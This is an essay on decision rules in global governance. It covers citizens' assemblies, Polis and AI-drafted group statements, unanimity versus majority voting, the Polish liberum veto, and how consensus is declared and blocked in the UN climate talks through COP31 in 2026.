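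The first global citizens' assembly met online in 2021. Its hundred members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks considering how humanity can address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", according to RIFS's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*. They produced a People's Declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow. The British minister presiding over the summit called the assembly "a fantastic initiative", but its slot was on the sidelines of the talks, the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported.

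Many people besides the hundred members shaped the result. Ten people from the founding organisations were in charge of strategy. A committee of nine experts oversaw the evidence, and an editor collated what the small groups had said before the whole assembly judged it. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the process in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. In a foreword, the political theorist John Dryzek lists some of the problems they found: some members thought they were there to learn rather than to deliberate, everything passed through English, and some members lived in war zones or had poor internet access.

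They also found few visible challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability. This seems the most serious problem, because a group can resemble the world's population and still represent only some of its views. Dryzek, Bowman and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Global Governance* that global bodies should reflect the range of people's discourses, or ways of seeing an issue. They think this can work without the world forming a single people or holding global elections. Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation's criticisms probably deserve more weight than its praise.

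A successor assembly of 105 members from about 60 countries met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes how the members were selected. An algorithm randomly picked points on the map, favouring populous places and, slightly, regions vulnerable to climate change, with a cap for each country. Local organisations near each point then recruited five to ten candidates, and a second algorithm chose one person per point so that the whole group matched the world's population on age, gender, education and other characteristics. Because local organisations decided whom to approach, the candidates were presumably people who trusted them and had the time.

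With so few seats, many groups will have no members. In a pure lottery for 105 places, a people of 40 million would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one. For the 4.4 million stateless people the UN counts, the chance is about 5%.

The assembly considered what changes, "if any", the world should make to how it grows, shares and eats food in order to feed everyone and tackle climate change. The wording allowed the answer "none", but the organisers had already tied food to climate to support the Brazilian government's plans for its climate summit, COP30. A question about hunger alone might have led to a different list of changes.

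The members agreed on 22 calls to action, including one that at least three quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practice. Each call had at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). The organisers say in Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* that the members talked "until they reached consensus". By this report's definition, it was a supermajority rather than consensus, since up to 15 of the 105 members could have voted against any call.

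Support for phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the sessions. Rich Wilson, who works for one of the organisations behind the assembly and wrote the Democracy Without Borders article, says "nobody engineered that". He may well be right, but measuring how much of the shift came from the choice of evidence would require a second assembly with different experts, or a comparison group.

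When the Brazilian presidency launched the scheme that includes the assembly, it promised ordinary citizens a "direct, formal role" in climate policy (PR Newswire: *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making*, 2025). But governments can ignore all 22 calls, as Wilson acknowledges. Dryzek and colleagues complain that much civil society participation in international institutions is a performance with little effect on decisions. A global assembly can easily become one too, because the people who run it don't control what happens to its work.

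### Mapping opinion with Polis

Polis, an open-source program from a group in Seattle, lets far more people take part by replacing conversation with votes on short statements. Someone poses a topic, participants write statements about it, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so a person who dislikes one can only vote against it or write a better one.

The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, because hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills them with the average vote on that statement. It then finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to draw a map that places people who vote alike close together. A clustering method divides the people on the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest group centre, recalculates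 the centres and repeats this until nobody changes group. The software tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates them most clearly.

To find statements that the groups share, Polis first estimates the level of agreement within each group as

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2).

The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with only a couple of votes from scoring 0% or 100%. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. A low estimate in any group lowers the product, so a statement cannot do well with support from one big group alone.

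In the three-faction example, suppose everyone votes on every statement. The table shows the scores when the software recognises all three factions and when it treats the second and third as one.

| Who agrees with the statement | Score with three groups | Score with the second and third factions merged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| First and second factions, but not the third | 0.06 | 0.65 |
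| First faction only | 0.002 | 0.02 |

When the program sorts participants into three groups, the 15 people in the third group have a near-veto over a statement that the other 85 support. They lose most of that power if the program does not identify them as a group. In a global exercise, a minority of 1% would be unlikely to form its own group unless it voted very differently from everybody else.

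B and C both score 0.90 because everyone agrees that each is better than the status quo, even though C gives most of the gain to the first faction. Vague statements also score well because few people object to them.

Letting anyone write statements spreads the power to make proposals, but the organisers still choose the topic, advertise it and remove statements they consider off-topic or abusive. Participants select themselves. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to work out how to regulate Uber. Officials still wrote the rules, which reflected several points the groups had in common, such as insurance for passengers.

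### An AI that drafts the common statement

A Polis map shows where people agree, but someone still has to write the text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, used a language model to write it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

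In the experiments, about five people each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose a few statements to show the group. The participants ranked those statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised statements, and the participants ranked them and chose between the best original and the best revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

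The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them from an online recruitment site. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who could not revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

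The criticism stage seems to help. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time, and it also did better than revisions the machine wrote without seeing the criticisms. In one set of trials, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read each other's opinions, agreement didn't increase. But groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation itself may matter more than whether a machine does it.

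Tessler and colleagues estimated from the wording how far each statement leaned towards each side. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first drafts gave their views a weight of 29%. This rose to 36% after the criticisms. On balance, though, people's own opinions moved towards the majority, which grew in roughly 30% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority could gain weight in the text while losing supporters. That loss is good if the majority had better arguments, but worrying if the minority merely gave in.

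They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from Britain. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later work is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind. In that study, 879 people in groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. Each group held three discussions, with a language model as live facilitator in at least two of them. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants liked it and said it made the discussion more inclusive,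 although measurements of who spoke showed no such improvement. They also trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the facilitator shifted the allocations. Each discussion lasted only five minutes, so longer ones might go better.

A facilitator did help when there was a right answer to find. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a post. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In some groups, an LLM that did not know the answer summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. Groups with this help chose correctly 56.5% of the time, against 32.6% without it. Such a facilitator might help people debating deep-sea mining to establish how much harm mining does,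 but the experiment doesn't show that it would help them decide how much harm is acceptable.

Who writes the summary matters more as a group grows, because people in a group of five can see whether the draft misrepresents them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, compared how well summaries of 1,000 opinions on subjects such as tariffs covered people who did and did not consider themselves a minority. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that language models systematically underrepresented minority views, and that the order in which they received the opinions affected the summary. People could criticise the draft, as in the Habermas Machine, but a thousand people would then have to read it, and someone would have to summarise their criticisms. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate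 on people's behalf to save them the effort. This has the same problem as Yudkowsky's proposal, because a person's predicted objection would replace a real one.

The developers' choice of goal matters too. Tessler and colleagues trained their system to produce statements that people endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises critics' objections that this builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement and still win everyone's approval as a fair account of it. Such a statement helps people understand each other but leaves the group without a decision. People should also be able to trace what became of their contribution and contest it.

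According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested in 2025 that participants may have approved of the machine's statements partly because they thought a machine was objective. The charity experiment gives some reason to take this seriously. But in a survey of 1,850 Germans cited in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it.

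### The people who did not take part

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, would object to letting an assembly decide even if it had perfect selection, neutral evidence and a faithful summary. She argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a group drawn by lottery stops resembling the public once it starts work, because its members learn things and change their minds while the rest of the population does not. If their conclusions became policy, everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they had not chosen and could not remove.

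The 29-point shift on animal farming illustrates the problem. The organisers present it as proof that discussion works, but it also means that the members' final views were probably quite far from those of the people they resembled. A livestock farmer in a country with no members has no obvious reason to accept the new opinion.

Fishkin defends assemblies by arguing that their results show what the public would conclude if it had the time and information, which gives everyone a reason to take them seriously. The political theorist Hélène Landemore considers a lottery a form of democratic representation in its own right, because everyone has the same chance of being picked. Neither reply fully answers Lafont's objection, because people haven't agreed to a conclusion just because they would reach it under better conditions, and an equal chance of being picked does little for those who weren't.

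Mark Warren and John Gastil point out that people constantly rely on others' judgement, and that a panel of ordinary citizens with nothing to gain may deserve more trust than a party or a lobby. In Oregon, panels of about twenty citizens have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings for the official voters' guide. Voters can ignore the page, so nobody has to defer to the panel. Lafont herself accepts such uses, and thinks assemblies are valuable for challenging a majority or raising neglected issues.

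Dryzek defends a global assembly on more practical grounds. He asks critics to compare it with what exists, such as haphazard UN consultations and campaign groups based mostly in rich countries. This is a persuasive case for holding assemblies, especially where people live under governments they cannot vote out, but a much weaker case for giving assemblies binding power.

A referendum can test whether the wider public agrees with an assembly's recommendations. Ireland held votes on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018 after assemblies had recommended change, and both passed with over 60%. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly backed a new voting system by 146 votes to 7 in 2004. The following year 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39% did. No institution can hold a worldwide referendum, so a global assembly sends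 its recommendations to governments.

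## What happens when every member can block

Governments often decide on a global assembly's recommendations by consensus, so a single objector can stop what all the others want. A serious argument for giving members that power was first made about taxes.

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should vote on each public project together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve them only unanimously or nearly so. He reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way to share the cost that leaves everybody better off, so a project isn't worth having if nobody can find one. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, explains that Wicksell wanted taxpayers to have the same protection as shoppers, who never have to pay more for something than they think it is worth. Wicksell expected governments to do more under this rule, because people would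 stop fighting useful projects once they no longer feared being overcharged.

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions" (online at Econlib), they imagine a self-interested person choosing a decision rule before knowing which decisions will come up. That person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on them. They shrink as the required share of votes rises and vanish under unanimity, because nobody agrees to be harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that people fail to strike. They grow with the required share. The best rule has the lowest total, so a sensible person might want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away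 their property and a much lower share for routine ones. If there were no decision costs, they would always choose unanimity.

Decision costs rise most steeply as the required level of agreement approaches unanimity. Under majority rule, a member who demands too much for their vote can be left out, because another member's vote will do. Under unanimity, each member has "a monopoly of an essential resource", their own consent, and can hold out for the whole benefit of the agreement. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, describes American towns where a change in land use can go ahead unless a fifth of the nearby owners object. Winning over 80% of the owners is much easier than winning over all of them, because the applicant can ignore the most stubborn.

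Consensus also becomes harder to reach as the number of members grows. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all members accept it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, with ten members, but 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, with two hundred, which is roughly the number of parties to the UN climate talks. If only 195 of the 200 had to accept, the proposal would pass about 98% of the time.

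Real governments influence each other, and drafters take out whatever is likely to provoke an objection. Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. If the 193 members decided independently, each would have to object to only about one resolution in 870 to produce that rate. So the calculation exaggerates how often large bodies deadlock. It better indicates how hard drafters have to work to avoid deadlock, and how much they may have to weaken a text.

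### The argument for simple majority

Douglas Rae, an American political scientist, also imagined a person choosing a rule in advance, but reached a different answer. He asked how often a typical member would get their way, meaning that a motion they support passes or one they oppose fails. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved that simple majority is best by this measure if members don't know their future preferences and vote independently.

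The table shows the result for a committee of five whose members are each equally likely to support or oppose any motion.

| Votes needed to pass a motion | Chance that a given member gets their way |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 63% |
| 5 of 5 | 53% |

Under unanimity, a member who opposes a motion always gets their way. A member who supports it gets their way only if the other four support it too, which happens one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. Averaging the two cases, a member gets their way 53% of the time. Majority rule does better because the larger side gets its way whenever the committee disagrees.

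The argument assumes that passing a bad motion is no worse than rejecting a good one, which Buchanan and Tullock's property owner would reject. If each opponent stands to lose nine times as much as each supporter stands to gain, a motion does more good than harm only if more than 90% of members support it. By the same arithmetic, one objector in a body of 200 should be able to block a motion only if that objector stands to lose at least 199 times as much as each supporter would gain. That could be true of a country about to lose its territory, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that dislikes a line in a budget.

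Independence is also a strong assumption. If the 55 members of the first faction in the three-faction example always vote together, they win every time, and the other 45 people get their way only when they agree with that faction. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) found that majority rule is best when people's preferences are independent, but that other rules can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. A persistent minority therefore has a good reason to reject Rae's argument.

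In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) look for a way to judge voting rules when the distribution of preferences is unknown. They require that at least one member get their way more than half the time, whatever the distribution. If a rule fails this test, everyone would do at least as well under the opposite rule, which reverses every decision. The only rules that always pass are majority rules that never produce a tie, though they may give members unequal weights. Unanimity can fail badly. Suppose nine members keep facing proposals that eight of them support, and one member, picked at random each time, objects. Every proposal fails, and each member gets their way only one time in nine.

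If members were as uncertain about the future as Rae assumed, even a body bound by unanimity would agree to drop it, because every member would expect to gain. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) considers members who share the same expectations and treat everyone's preferences as independent. Among rules that treat members equally and never count extra support against a proposal, simple majority is the only one that such members would vote to keep. WTO members have not agreed to drop unanimity, presumably because many of them have a fairly good idea of which votes they would lose.

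### A right to whatever is already in force

Unanimity favors the status quo over change. In the three-faction example, everyone accepted the compromise, B, because they preferred it to the status quo, Q. Suppose Q becomes worth 65 to each member of the third faction instead of 50, perhaps because they have learned to profit from the existing rules. B is still worth only 60 to them, so they object. No other option can pass either, so these 15 people can keep the other 85 at Q, where the average is 40.75 instead of 74 under B.

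If B had already been in force, those 15 people would have wanted to return to Q, and the other 85 could have stopped them. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on where the group starts.

The third faction might let B pass in exchange for payment, if people can transfer points to each other like money. Its fifteen members would lose 5 points each, so 75 points would compensate them all. The other 85 would gain 40 points each, or 3,400 in total. Any payment between 75 and 3,400 would leave nobody worse off than under Q, so the third faction can ask for almost the whole gain while the others offer barely more than 75. Both sides have reason to hide how much they would accept. How long each can hold out depends partly on what it could get without a deal.

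Every individual also has a veto, including people who like B. Once the fifteen start collecting payments, a member of the first faction who stands to gain 40 may claim to dislike B too, and nobody can verify the claim. The group could spend more on bargaining than B is worth.

Buchanan and Tullock defend compensation because it tests whether a change is worth its cost. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, they give the example of a factory whose smoke harms nearby residents. The community could tax the residents to pay for equipment that cleans the smoke. If clean air is worth more to the residents than the equipment costs, everybody can agree to this.

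But the residents then pay the factory to stop harming them, because it was free to pollute when the bargaining began. The claim that unanimity eliminates external costs applies only to harm from new collective decisions, not to harm the status quo already causes. The islanders losing land to the sea are in much the same position as the factory's neighbours, except that they may have little to pay with.

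Wicksell saw some of this danger. Thomas notes that Wicksell wanted heavy inheritance taxes to make people's starting positions more equal, and that he counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice. That helps explain why he would accept approximate unanimity. But the people with the largest inheritances could veto the tax.

### One deputy against the parliament

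The best-known historical case is the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in central and eastern Europe. Its deputies, nobles sent by local assemblies, had long tried to decide by general agreement. This worked tolerably well while they could press a lone objector to give way. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending the session and left, and the others accepted that his objection had ended the session. Because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, a single objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed. This power became known as the *liberum veto*, or free veto.

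Roughly 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763. About a third of them passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

Powerful landowners used the veto through deputies who depended on them, and foreign governments paid deputies to break up sessions, although in theory the veto made the poorest noble equal to the richest. Anyone who wanted to stop a tax for the army needed to buy only one vote. Russia and Prussia had an interest in keeping the Commonwealth weak, and in 1764 they agreed to protect its constitution, including the veto. In 1768 Russia forced the Sejm to make the veto part of the permanent law.

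The deputies could get round the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league under which the Sejm decided by majority. Russia, Prussia and Austria took advantage of this in 1773 so that no single deputy could block approval of their seizure of almost a third of the country. Polish reformers later used a confederated Sejm to pass the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three neighbours had taken the rest of the country.

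The veto was only one cause of the Commonwealth's collapse. The country had also been through devastating wars and had much stronger neighbours. Modern consensus is also usually milder, since an objection blocks one item and not the rest of the meeting's work. The difference shrinks when negotiators follow the common principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, because one government can then hold up a whole package over a single paragraph.

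### Voting against one's own evidence

A unanimity rule can lead to the wrong decision even when all members want the same thing. Suppose nine governments want to ban deep-sea mining if it does serious harm and allow it otherwise, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. Each government has its own secret study, which has a 70% chance of being right, and the ban needs all nine votes.

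A government's vote affects the result only if the other eight all vote for the ban. If those eight vote according to their studies, then eight studies found harm, and one contrary study cannot outweigh them. So a government whose study found no harm should still vote for the ban. But if every government reasoned this way, they would all vote for the ban and nobody would learn anything from the votes.

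In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by acting differently. In this case, the equilibrium is for governments whose studies found harm to always vote for the ban, and for those whose studies found none to vote for it about 77% of the time. The table compares the results.

| Rule and behaviour | Chance of adopting a needless ban | Chance of rejecting a needed ban |
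|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own study | Almost 0% | 96% |
| Unanimity, in equilibrium | 20% | 48% |
| Simple majority | 10% | 10% |

Unanimity makes a needless ban twice as likely here as simple majority does, although people usually defend it as a safeguard against rash action. It also makes a needed ban much less likely to pass.

This reasoning comes from Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). *Convicting the Innocent* shows that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead juries to convict many innocent people and acquit many guilty ones, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people. In the mining example, the chance of a needless ban also rises with group size, from 14% with three governments to 20% with nine, and it approaches 23% in a very large group. Under majority rule, both kinds of error fall towards zero as the group grows.

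*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people vote this way by giving groups of three or six a similar choice. Under unanimity, many participants whose private information pointed to innocence voted for the equivalent of conviction. The theory described individuals well but predicted group decisions less well.

However, governments can talk before they vote. If the nine shared their studies, they could count them. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) showed that when jurors can communicate, or a split jury leads to a new trial, honest voting can be an equilibrium, and unanimity then makes fewer mistakes than any other voting rule. The original result therefore fails under some conditions, but jurors will share what they know only if they want nearly the same thing. A government that expects to profit from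 mining has reason to withhold a damaging study. Discussion also takes time, and some of the evidence may be classified.

### Separating "no" from "veto"

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes a remedy that lets every member keep a veto. Each member votes yes, no or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it.

Under unanimity, a government with weak evidence against the ban has to either hide that evidence or block the ban. If it can vote "no" without vetoing, its evidence is counted and the majority decides. The nine governments can then vote according to their studies, and the chance of a mistake falls to 10%, the same as under majority rule. A government with conclusive evidence, or with a vital interest at stake, can still veto. Consensus has the same defect as unanimity, because doubts that delegates voice in speeches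 without objecting are not counted.

In the model, Bouton and colleagues prove that no member does worse under the new rule than under unanimity, whatever its evidence or private interests. Members who dislike the proposal for their own reasons veto it under both rules. The others make fewer mistakes under the new rule, unless one piece of contrary evidence is enough to settle the matter. In that case the two rules work equally well. So even a member who already knows its position should have no reason to oppose the switch.

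The new rule has a second equilibrium in which the old problem returns. If nobody expects anyone to vote a plain "no", one such vote changes nothing, and members behave as they would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this equilibrium unlikely because it breaks down once a few members start voting a plain "no".

The UN Security Council moved towards such a rule by letting permanent members abstain without vetoing, although its charter seems to require their agreement. In 1947 Britain abstained on a resolution calling for an end to fighting. It explained that it didn't want its abstention to defeat a text that otherwise had the necessary majority, because everybody clearly wanted the war to stop. From 1946 to 1997 the Council adopted 300 resolutions, over 28% of the total, without the explicit support of all five permanent members. An abstention still works as a "no" in the count,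 because a resolution needs nine votes in favour. It is hard to say how many of the 300 resolutions a stricter reading of the charter would have stopped, since some abstainers might have voted yes if forced to choose.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested the idea at the University of Bonn. They ran 48 sessions, each with 18 students who played 50 rounds. In every round the computer split the students into two random groups of nine and secretly picked a red or a blue jar for each group. Each student saw one ball drawn from their group's jar and then voted without talking. Each member earned 100 points if the group chose the right jar and 10 if it didn't. Red was the status quo, so under unanimity the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it.

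In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In a second version, 30% of the balls in the red jar were red, compared with 1% in the blue jar, so drawing a red ball was nearly conclusive evidence for the red jar. Each rule had six sessions in each version. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the last 25 rounds, after they had had time to learn.

| Rule | Wrong decisions, 70% version | Wrong decisions, red ball nearly conclusive |
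|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Majority with veto, different labels | 36.3% | 15.7% |

In the main version, letting students vote "no" without vetoing cut mistakes by two thirds, and groups did about as well as under simple majority. Under unanimity, 47% of students with a red ball blocked blue, twice the share that the theory predicts. When they could vote "red" instead, only 2% used the veto. Groups under unanimity almost never made the dangerous error in the theory, which is choosing blue wrongly, but they repeatedly rejected blue when it was right.

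When a red ball was nearly conclusive, simple majority did much worse than the two rules with a veto, unanimity and majority with veto. The small gap between those two could easily be due to chance. Majority with veto looks best overall because it was the only rule with few mistakes in both versions.

The last row of the table shows that the benefit of majority with veto can depend on how the options are labelled. The rule was the same, but the buttons read "blue", "abstain" and "red", and "red" was the veto. In the main version, 28% of students with a red ball pressed it, perhaps because it matched their ball, and nearly all the benefit disappeared. Bouton and colleagues doubt that a change of labels would mislead experienced diplomats. That is plausible, but they tested only students. A body that adopts the rule should make the plain "no" the obvious way to disagree.

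All of this helps members who share a goal but disagree about the facts. When they want different things, a separate "no" makes little difference, and the third faction would still veto B. Bouton and colleagues suggest that a body could pass a proposal by majority unless vetoes exceed a set number, though they don't prove that this works. A limit of fifteen vetoes would let B pass, but it would also allow a proposal that ruined fifteen people, provided most of the others voted for it.

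## How consensus is declared and blocked in the UN climate talks

Almost every decision under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty that governs the UN climate talks, requires consensus, but the talks have never settled how many objections it takes to block a decision. In Copenhagen in 2009, six governments kept the conference from adopting its main agreement. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected, and the chair adopted the agreement anyway. What consensus means in practice depends a good deal on who is in the chair.

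### The rule that governments never adopted

The talks run on consensus because governments could not agree on any other way to make decisions. The convention required them to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. The secretariat's draft followed ordinary UN practice. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) reproduces it, with rule 42, on voting, still in the square brackets that mark disputed text. In one version, governments would first try to reach consensus on matters of substance, and if every effort failed, two thirds of those present and voting could decide. The other required consensus on all matters of substance except money, which two thirds could decide.

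Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces the deadlock to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and above all to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. A consensus rule would let them block a stronger treaty with binding emissions limits, which was already under discussion. Lobbyists with links to American fossil-fuel and car companies advised them, passing notes or whispering to their delegates during meetings. Eventually the chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela, barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

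Like oil producers, the United States, France and other donors wanted a veto. They insisted on consensus for decisions about money because developing countries could have outvoted them. Support was growing for a rule requiring majorities of both donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU governments refused. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including those about money. This appealed to developing countries, but OPEC could be sure the donors would reject it. Some of the governments that now complain about oil producers' vetoes therefore helped to keep rule 42 in brackets.

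Many people at the time saw the missing rule as a bureaucratic matter, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows the talks. Governments have since applied the other draft rules as if they had adopted them. They can still vote on a few things. Three quarters of them can amend the convention, and a simple majority can overrule a chair on a point of order. But they avoid voting even where the rules allow it. When they chose Bonn as the secretariat's home by secret ballot in 1995, Estrada called the ballot an "informal confidential survey".

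### From draft text to gavel

The UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017) describes how a text becomes a decision. The secretariat drafts the agenda with the conference president, and governments adopt it by consensus. If they disagree about an item, they usually set it aside while the president consults, so that work on the other items can start. Most negotiation takes place in contact groups, which are open to every government but work only in English. For the hardest questions, the president can call a closed meeting of "friends of the chair", choose whom to invite and run it without formal rules. The guide advises presidents to include all the main negotiating groups and to report the results to everyone else.

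Governments normally submit the proposals, but the conference president may also submit one. That makes the president an agenda setter in the last days, when governments are running out of time to write their own compromise. Delegations should receive a text at least a day before they discuss it, although the president can waive this.

The text then goes to the closing plenary, where two thirds of the parties must be present. The president asks for objections, says something like "I hear no objections, it is so decided" and bangs a gavel. A government that wants to block the text must object formally at this point. Without consensus, the item moves automatically to the next session under draft rule 16.

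Depledge's history of the talks shows how differently presidents have treated objections.

| Conference | Who objected or asked to speak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1995 | A handful of countries, mainly OPEC members | The president adopted the mandate for a new treaty |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | The conference did not adopt the accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president adopted the agreements |
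| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The president adopted the amendment without giving Russia the floor |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua | The president adopted the Paris Agreement without acknowledging the request to speak |
| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | The conference did not "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming |

Cancún set the clearest precedent for declaring consensus over an objection. Bolivia's delegate, Pablo Solón, argued that the pledges in the text were so weak they could allow 4°C of warming. The conference president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that "consensus does not mean unanimity" and that one delegation had no right of veto, and she declared the text adopted.

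Bolivia had plainly objected, so her ruling is hard to reconcile with the UN's own legal advice, which the guide quotes. But if Bolivia had raised a point of order and appealed against the ruling, the other governments would have voted on the appeal, and the ruling would have stood unless a majority opposed it. Very few would have opposed it after the failure in Copenhagen. A president who overrides a lone objector is in effect relying on majority support without holding a vote.

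This is risky when the objector is powerful. After Doha, Russia demanded a full review of how the talks take decisions, and the resulting dispute over the agenda paralysed one of the permanent negotiating bodies for a whole session in 2013. Presidents can also misjudge how countries will react. Down To Earth's *Are UN climate summits a waste of time?* describes how Brazil's presidency rushed through a series of decisions in Belém in 2025 without letting others intervene, and how the EU and some African and Latin American countries protested.

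### The collapse in Antalya

The 31st conference, COP31, opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026. Turkey held the presidency, while Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. The two countries wanted a "cover decision", a general political statement to accompany the decisions on separate agenda items.

Three years earlier, in Dubai, governments had agreed by consensus to transition away from fossil fuels. Many wanted to build on this in Belém, but settled for "roadmaps" outside the formal talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30*. In Antalya, some of them would no longer accept a text that left out fossil fuels.

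Panama announced this in advance. On 19 November its environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, wrote to the COP31 presidency that Panama would formally object to any outcome that did not meet its eight demands, including a cap on world oil production at current levels. Carbon Brief's *Panama will ‘formally object to’ COP31 outcome* (2026) called the letter "highly unusual".

Saudi Arabia and other oil producers wanted fossil fuels left out of the text. Hindustan Times' *What next after COP31* reports that an earlier draft had mentioned them six times. Bowen said afterwards that some governments had insisted on a mention, while others had said that "if it was mentioned, they would veto" (Mint, *COP31 talks collapse*). This threat got the mentions removed before the plenary, so the opponents of fossil-fuel language never had to object there.

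The final version, known as the Antalya Pact, reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and acknowledged that the world was likely to exceed it. It called for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035, and for a huge expansion of carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from sources such as power stations. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reported that the 19 November draft had tied the electricity target to tripling renewable capacity, but the final text did not. It alluded to the Dubai agreement without naming coal, oil or gas. It also gave no starting figure for an earlier promise to triple funding to help poorer countries adapt to climate change, and the African countries' negotiating group criticised this omission, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

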